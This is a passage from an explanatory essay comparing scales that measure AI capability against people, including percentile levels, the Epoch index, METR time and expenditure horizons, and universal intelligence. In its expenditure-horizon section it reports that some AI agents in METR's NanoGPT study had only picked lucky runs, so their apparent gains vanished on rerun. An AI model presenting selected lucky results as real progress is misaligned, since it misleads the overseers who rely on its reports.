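Converting the profile into SDs would create another problem, because people hardly vary at some tasks. Suppose adults correctly count the letters in a word 99% of the time, with an SD of one percentage point. A model that gets 79% right is then 20 SDs below average, although its errors might cause little trouble. On digit span, the phone was a million SDs above average. An average of SDs across many tasks would mostly reflect the few tasks where people are nearly identical or where computers have an enormous advantage, whether or not those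 tasks are important.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) do not combine the profile of abilities into a single score. They list ten abilities of their own, including learning, attention and social cognition, and would give the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions to AI systems and to a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The result for each ability is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. Like other rarity measures, this cannot show how far a system is above the best person in the sample, but it avoids having to decide how much weight to give social cognition relative to reasoning.

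### Better than people at everything

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three imaginary systems, one of which outperforms everyone in the human sample on all ten abilities. Most of the objections to a single scale matter less for such a system. Suppose the machine in the earlier example improves from −2 to +2 SD on visual tests and stays at +8 SD on verbal ones. Its average still depends on the weights we choose, but it will always be between +2 and +8 SD, which is above the average person. If the machine scores higher than every living person on each test, we can call it superhuman on those tests without choosing any weights.

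Measurement invariance also matters less here. We need it to infer a hidden ability from a test score, but not to see that a machine translates more accurately or proves more theorems than any person. If the tasks are valuable in themselves, it doesn't matter whether the machine reasons anything like a human.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a superintelligence would have no significant deficits compared with people. They think an uneven system is much more likely, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's.

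The evidence so far offers some support for both views. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on research-engineering tasks when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. Which group scored higher depended on the time limit, even within one set of tasks. The review also lists physical work as a human strength, since robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

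But many human advantages have shrunk. On GAIA, a set of questions that are easy for people but require several steps and tools, people scored 92% in 2023 and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%. AI agents have since improved substantially. Margondai and colleagues write that once AI overtakes experts on a task, it doesn't fall behind again. The 32-hour result comes from models released by 2024, and newer models have done better in long experiments. Even if a difference in architecture explains why certain tasks are hard for AI, those tasks may not stay hard.

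Confirming that a machine had no weaknesses left would be harder. Ten abilities, or a thousand tasks, are only a sample of what people can do, and whoever chooses the sample can only test for weaknesses they have thought of. KataGo had beaten strong players for years before anyone discovered that it could lose games in which a ring of stones formed.

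## Scales that do not use human standard deviations

Standard deviations derived from ranks can't measure how far ahead a machine is once it outperforms everyone. Researchers have built other scales for comparing AI systems with people or with each other. Some of these also stop at or near the best human, while others go further but are harder to interpret.

### Percentile levels

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which grades a system by the share of skilled adults it outperforms. The normal curve turns the grades into SDs:

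| Level | Performance | In SDs among skilled adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile | 0 to +1.3 |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | +1.3 to +2.3 |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | +2.3 to the best person |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | No value |

"Levels of AGI" grades systems separately for narrow tasks and for a wide range of tasks. It rated Stockfish as superhuman at chess and ChatGPT as emerging in general ability.

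Level 5 has no upper limit, so a chess program one rating point above Carlsen would get the same grade as one that plays perfectly.

Even the lower edge of level 5 is hard to locate. Burnell and colleagues, whose ten-ability profile builds on the 2023 levels, considered requiring a system to match the best person in the human sample on every ability, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. In samples of 1,000 people drawn from a normal curve, the median varies by about 0.04 SD from one sample to the next, the 99th percentile by 0.12 SD and the best person's score by 0.35 SD. The best person's expected score also rises with sample size, from +3.2 SD among 1,000 people to +3.9 SD among 10,000. A machine could therefore lose its superhuman grade without any change in its ability if researchers tested more people.

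### The share of humanity that would succeed

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, place questions on a scale according to how many people could answer them. If a share p of the world's population would succeed, the question's level is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in a thousand can answer a level 3 question. A machine's level depends on the difficulty of the questions it can answer. A machine gets a profile of levels on 18 scales, for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, instead of a single total.

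Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers estimate p and B in four steps:

1. They collect questions from published tests, along with the share of test-takers who answered each one correctly. One question from PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds, asks how fast a man walks given the length of his steps, and 19% got it right.
2. A language model follows a written rubric to rate how much each question demands of each of the 18 abilities, from 0 to 5 or more.
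3. Language models also receive the question, the 19% and a description of the test-takers, and estimate what share of all living people would succeed. The instructions tell them to consider age, schooling, health and how much people forget after leaving school.
4. For each ability, the researchers select the questions that demand at least as much of it as of any other ability. They average the difficulty of these questions at each rubric level, measured as the base-10 logarithm of 1/p, and fit a straight line. If the line has slope m, then B = 10^m.

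The rubric's designers assumed a base of about 10 for every ability. The fitted bases range from 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes, to 5.1 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Moving up five levels therefore makes success 33 million times as rare on volume, about 3,400 times as rare on knowledge and only ten times as rare on comprehension. After adjusting for this, Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher among people on knowledge than on other abilities.

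Some of the low bases may result from the format of the tests. Two of the five sources consist of multiple-choice questions, and because of lucky guesses, the formula can't put a question with four answer options above level 0.6, however hard it is.

The estimates of p are also uncertain. Romero and colleagues checked the method by giving language models the results of a subgroup, such as one country or one sex, and asking them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests, the predictions were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when they assumed that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test, the predictions were wrong by 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 under the same assumption. The TIMSS predictions correlated at about 0.6 with real results in a group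 of countries that included the United States and England, but hardly at all in a group that included Singapore, South Korea and Egypt.

The step from test-takers to humanity has no such check. On ICAR, one language model's estimates for the world differed from the test-takers' results by 17 points on average and another's by 34, so the answer depends a lot on which language model is used. The world's population also includes babies and old people whose abilities have declined, which makes "human level" easier for a machine to reach than it would be against healthy, educated adults.

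On the normal curve, levels and SDs are two ways of writing the same rarity. With B = 10:

| Position by rarity | Share of people | Level |
|---|---|---|
| +2 SD | 1 in 44 | 1.6 |
| +4 SD | 1 in 31,600 | 4.5 |
| +6 SD | 1 in a billion | 9.0 |
| +6.3 SD | 1 in 8 billion | 9.9 |
| +8 SD | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 15.2 |
| +11 SD | 1 in 5 × 10²⁷ | 27.7 |

The level grows roughly with the square of the number of SDs. Greenblatt's rank model is simpler on this scale because a 20-fold improvement in rank always adds 1.3 levels.

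No living person provides a reference point for any level above about 10, and a question that nobody could answer would have an infinite level. Romero and colleagues argue that people are needed only to set the unit. We could base a unit of length on the average human foot and still measure things much longer than any foot. But we can't lay test questions end to end as we can lengths, so to use the scale above the human range, we have to assume that the line fitted to levels 1 to 5 continues to level 28. No success rate could confirm or contradict that assumption above level 10.

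### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, avoids this limit by building its scale from the successes and failures of AI models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the current index:

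expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that differs between benchmarks. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch estimates C, D and α together for all models and benchmarks, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

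Epoch's scale, like Elo ratings, has no natural zero. The size of a point is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 142.7 for o1 that December and 147.1 for o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. In September 2026, Epoch rated GPT-6 Astra at 167. A 14-point gain raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. It would take a model from 20% to 83% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but only from 20% to 43% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, because WeirdML's slope is much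 shallower.

The index has no maximum and no special point at the level of the best human. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that a score means nothing unless it is compared with another model's. The index works only while there are benchmarks that models sometimes fail. Ho and colleagues suspect that it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model scores near zero on them. Developers can also raise a model's score by training it for particular benchmarks.

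Its main assumption is that one number can describe a model. Anthropic's models do better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that uses images. This is a modest problem when comparing models, because the predictions are usually good on benchmarks with plenty of data, but it is a serious problem when people are placed on the scale.

### Human groups on the same index

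In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the original version of the index by treating groups of them as if they were AI models. It took the groups' scores from earlier studies and fitted them together with the models' scores. The results are on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, before Epoch's conversion to 130 and 150.

| Group or model | Capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
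| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

On this scale, we can state a lead over the best human without imagining extra Earths. If an ASI must exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed a typical professional, represented here by the domain expert, it would have a capability of about 8.5. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, going from GPT-5 to this ASI would take about ten years.

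But the human figures are too weak to support such a calculation. The top performer's position depends on two scores of 90%, one from the leading player on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken and the other from the mathematics medallist who took MATH in 2021. OpenAI's o1 beat the medallist's score in 2024, so the top performer's large lead over GPT-5 must come mostly from the photograph test. Most of the other groups have two to four scores each.

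The order of the groups also depends on which tests are included. The Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense and visual puzzles, because they are easy for people and have been hard for models. When it put them back, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Ordinary people had mostly taken the tests that are hard for AI, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, so ordinary people's scores rose for solving what machines could not. The Lab then filled in some missing scores with estimates, which moved most expert groups back above the average human, though the average human still looked too capable.

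*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies that measured human performance for comparison with AI and found common shortcomings in their methods, including small samples of whoever was available and different questions for people and machines. Better data would improve these comparisons, but it would not rank people and models in a single order, because average people beat many models on common-sense puzzles and lose to them on science questions.

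Some newer benchmarks leave people off the scale. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which tests AI agents on computer science problems, fits an index like Epoch's to how far each agent's solution beats or falls short of a human one. The human solution gets no score of its own because it is the baseline for these comparisons.

### Time horizon

METR's time horizon uses the length of a task as its difficulty. Skilled people do each task first, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits the curve

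chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a horizon of two hours has a 50% chance at a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and a better chance at shorter ones. The agent's own working time doesn't count.

An hour of work is easier to understand than a point on Epoch's index. METR's time horizons also depend less than SDs do on which people are chosen for comparison. If METR hired people who took twice as long on every task, every horizon would double, but the rate of progress would stay the same.

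In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, few of which are long enough for such an agent to fail about half the time.

METR could collect longer tasks, although timing a person on a six-month task is expensive. More fundamentally, the scale includes only tasks that people can do. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians would never have managed it, so the "human time" depends on including someone like Wiles. A proof that no human could find has no human time. A very long horizon also doesn't require superhuman insight, since a machine of ordinary ability that never lost track of its work might have a horizon of decades.

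Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon in minutes is about e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is a model's score on their capability scale. This formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

This conversion works for models but not for people. The domain expert's capability of 2.54 would correspond to a horizon of about two hours, and the average human's 0.55 to about five seconds, though average people can do longer tasks than that. Models that score higher on benchmarks have also been able to do longer tasks, but a person can be bad at science questions and still plan a wedding. The formula gives a horizon of about 3,100 hours for a model with the top performer's capability of 4.53, but because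 it fails for people, it is a poor guide to what such a model could do.

### Expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed measuring agents by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human workers would make the same progress on a problem. The agent achieves more per dollar below this budget, and people achieve more above it. The measure uses a continuous score instead of the time horizon's pass or fail, and it counts the cost of experiments as well as wages and the agent's computing.

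METR used the NanoGPT speedrun as an example. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Two leading contributors described how long their improvements had taken, and their answers implied about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The AI agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026, and had continuous access to a cluster of graphics processors.

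The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR ran the final programs again, so these agents had only been selecting lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Even so, a person with $3,000 would be expected to speed up training by only about 1.2%, or one second. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, but it expects comparisons between agents to be more reliable because an error in that estimate would change all their horizons in a similar way.

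A company can't double its gain by running an agent twice. METR compares the agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. It clears them quickly and cheaply, so little is left for a second run. People work more slowly but can reach higher branches.

The expenditure horizon is therefore defined only if agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, because otherwise the two curves never cross. METR notes that if agents no longer ran out sooner across AI research, many definitions would count the research as automated. When the horizon is undefined, researchers could compare costs directly. For example, an agent that spent $250 on each 1% gain at every budget would be ten times as cost-effective as the NanoGPT contributors.

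Such a ratio, like the compute multipliers in TasteVal, still has a clear meaning for abilities beyond the best human's. But it depends on prices as well as ability. If the rent for graphics processors halved, the agent would become more cost-effective without getting any better at research. The ratio also applies only to problems with a numerical target and fairly steady progress, which excludes work such as improving a theory of physics, where a 1% improvement has no agreed price.

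### Universal intelligence

All these scales depend on people, on existing AI models or on a particular set of tasks. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that uses none of them. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and became an author of both the 2023 levels and the ten-ability profile. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

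The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards total at most 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion.

Legg and Hutter weight tasks by simplicity, following the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. This is one answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that there is no correct way to weight tasks. An agent scores well if it can learn to do well in many environments it has never seen, as long as most of them are simple. In principle, machines, people and animals can all have a score, and defining it doesn't require testing humans.

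But nobody can calculate the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can find the shortest program for every environment. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation that samples random short programs and tests agents on them. It works for simple learning programs but is far from a test for a superintelligence.

The weights also depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a simple environment. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of language can bring an agent's score close to the maximum or the minimum. So the definition replaces the choice of tasks with a choice of language, and it gives no reason to prefer any particular language.

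Even an exact score might be a poor measure of a machine's lead. If the shortest simulation of a research laboratory took 10,000 bits, its weight would be about 10^(−3,010). A machine that ran the laboratory brilliantly would score almost no higher than one that did nothing there. Some hard problems, such as factoring large numbers, have short programs, so able machines could gain more on those. The scale also has a maximum, reached by an ideal agent called AIXI that Hutter had described earlier and that no computer could run. Scores near the maximum could differ only slightly even if the practical differences between the machines were enormous.

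| Scale | Unit | Human data needed | Meaning beyond the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile levels | Share of skilled adults outperformed | Scores from a large sample on the same tasks | One level for everything |
| World-population level | A factor of B in the share of people who succeed | Test results, extrapolated to all of humanity | No observable meaning above about level 10, with B = 10 |
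| Epoch Capabilities Index | A twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | None, unless people are placed on it | Continues while models fail some benchmarks |
| Time horizon | Hours of skilled human work | A human time for each task | Longer tasks, but none that people can't do |
| Expenditure horizon | Dollars | The cost of human progress on the same problem | Undefined if agents are cheaper at every budget |
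| Universal intelligence | Weighted reward, up to a maximum | None | Defined, but impossible to calculate |
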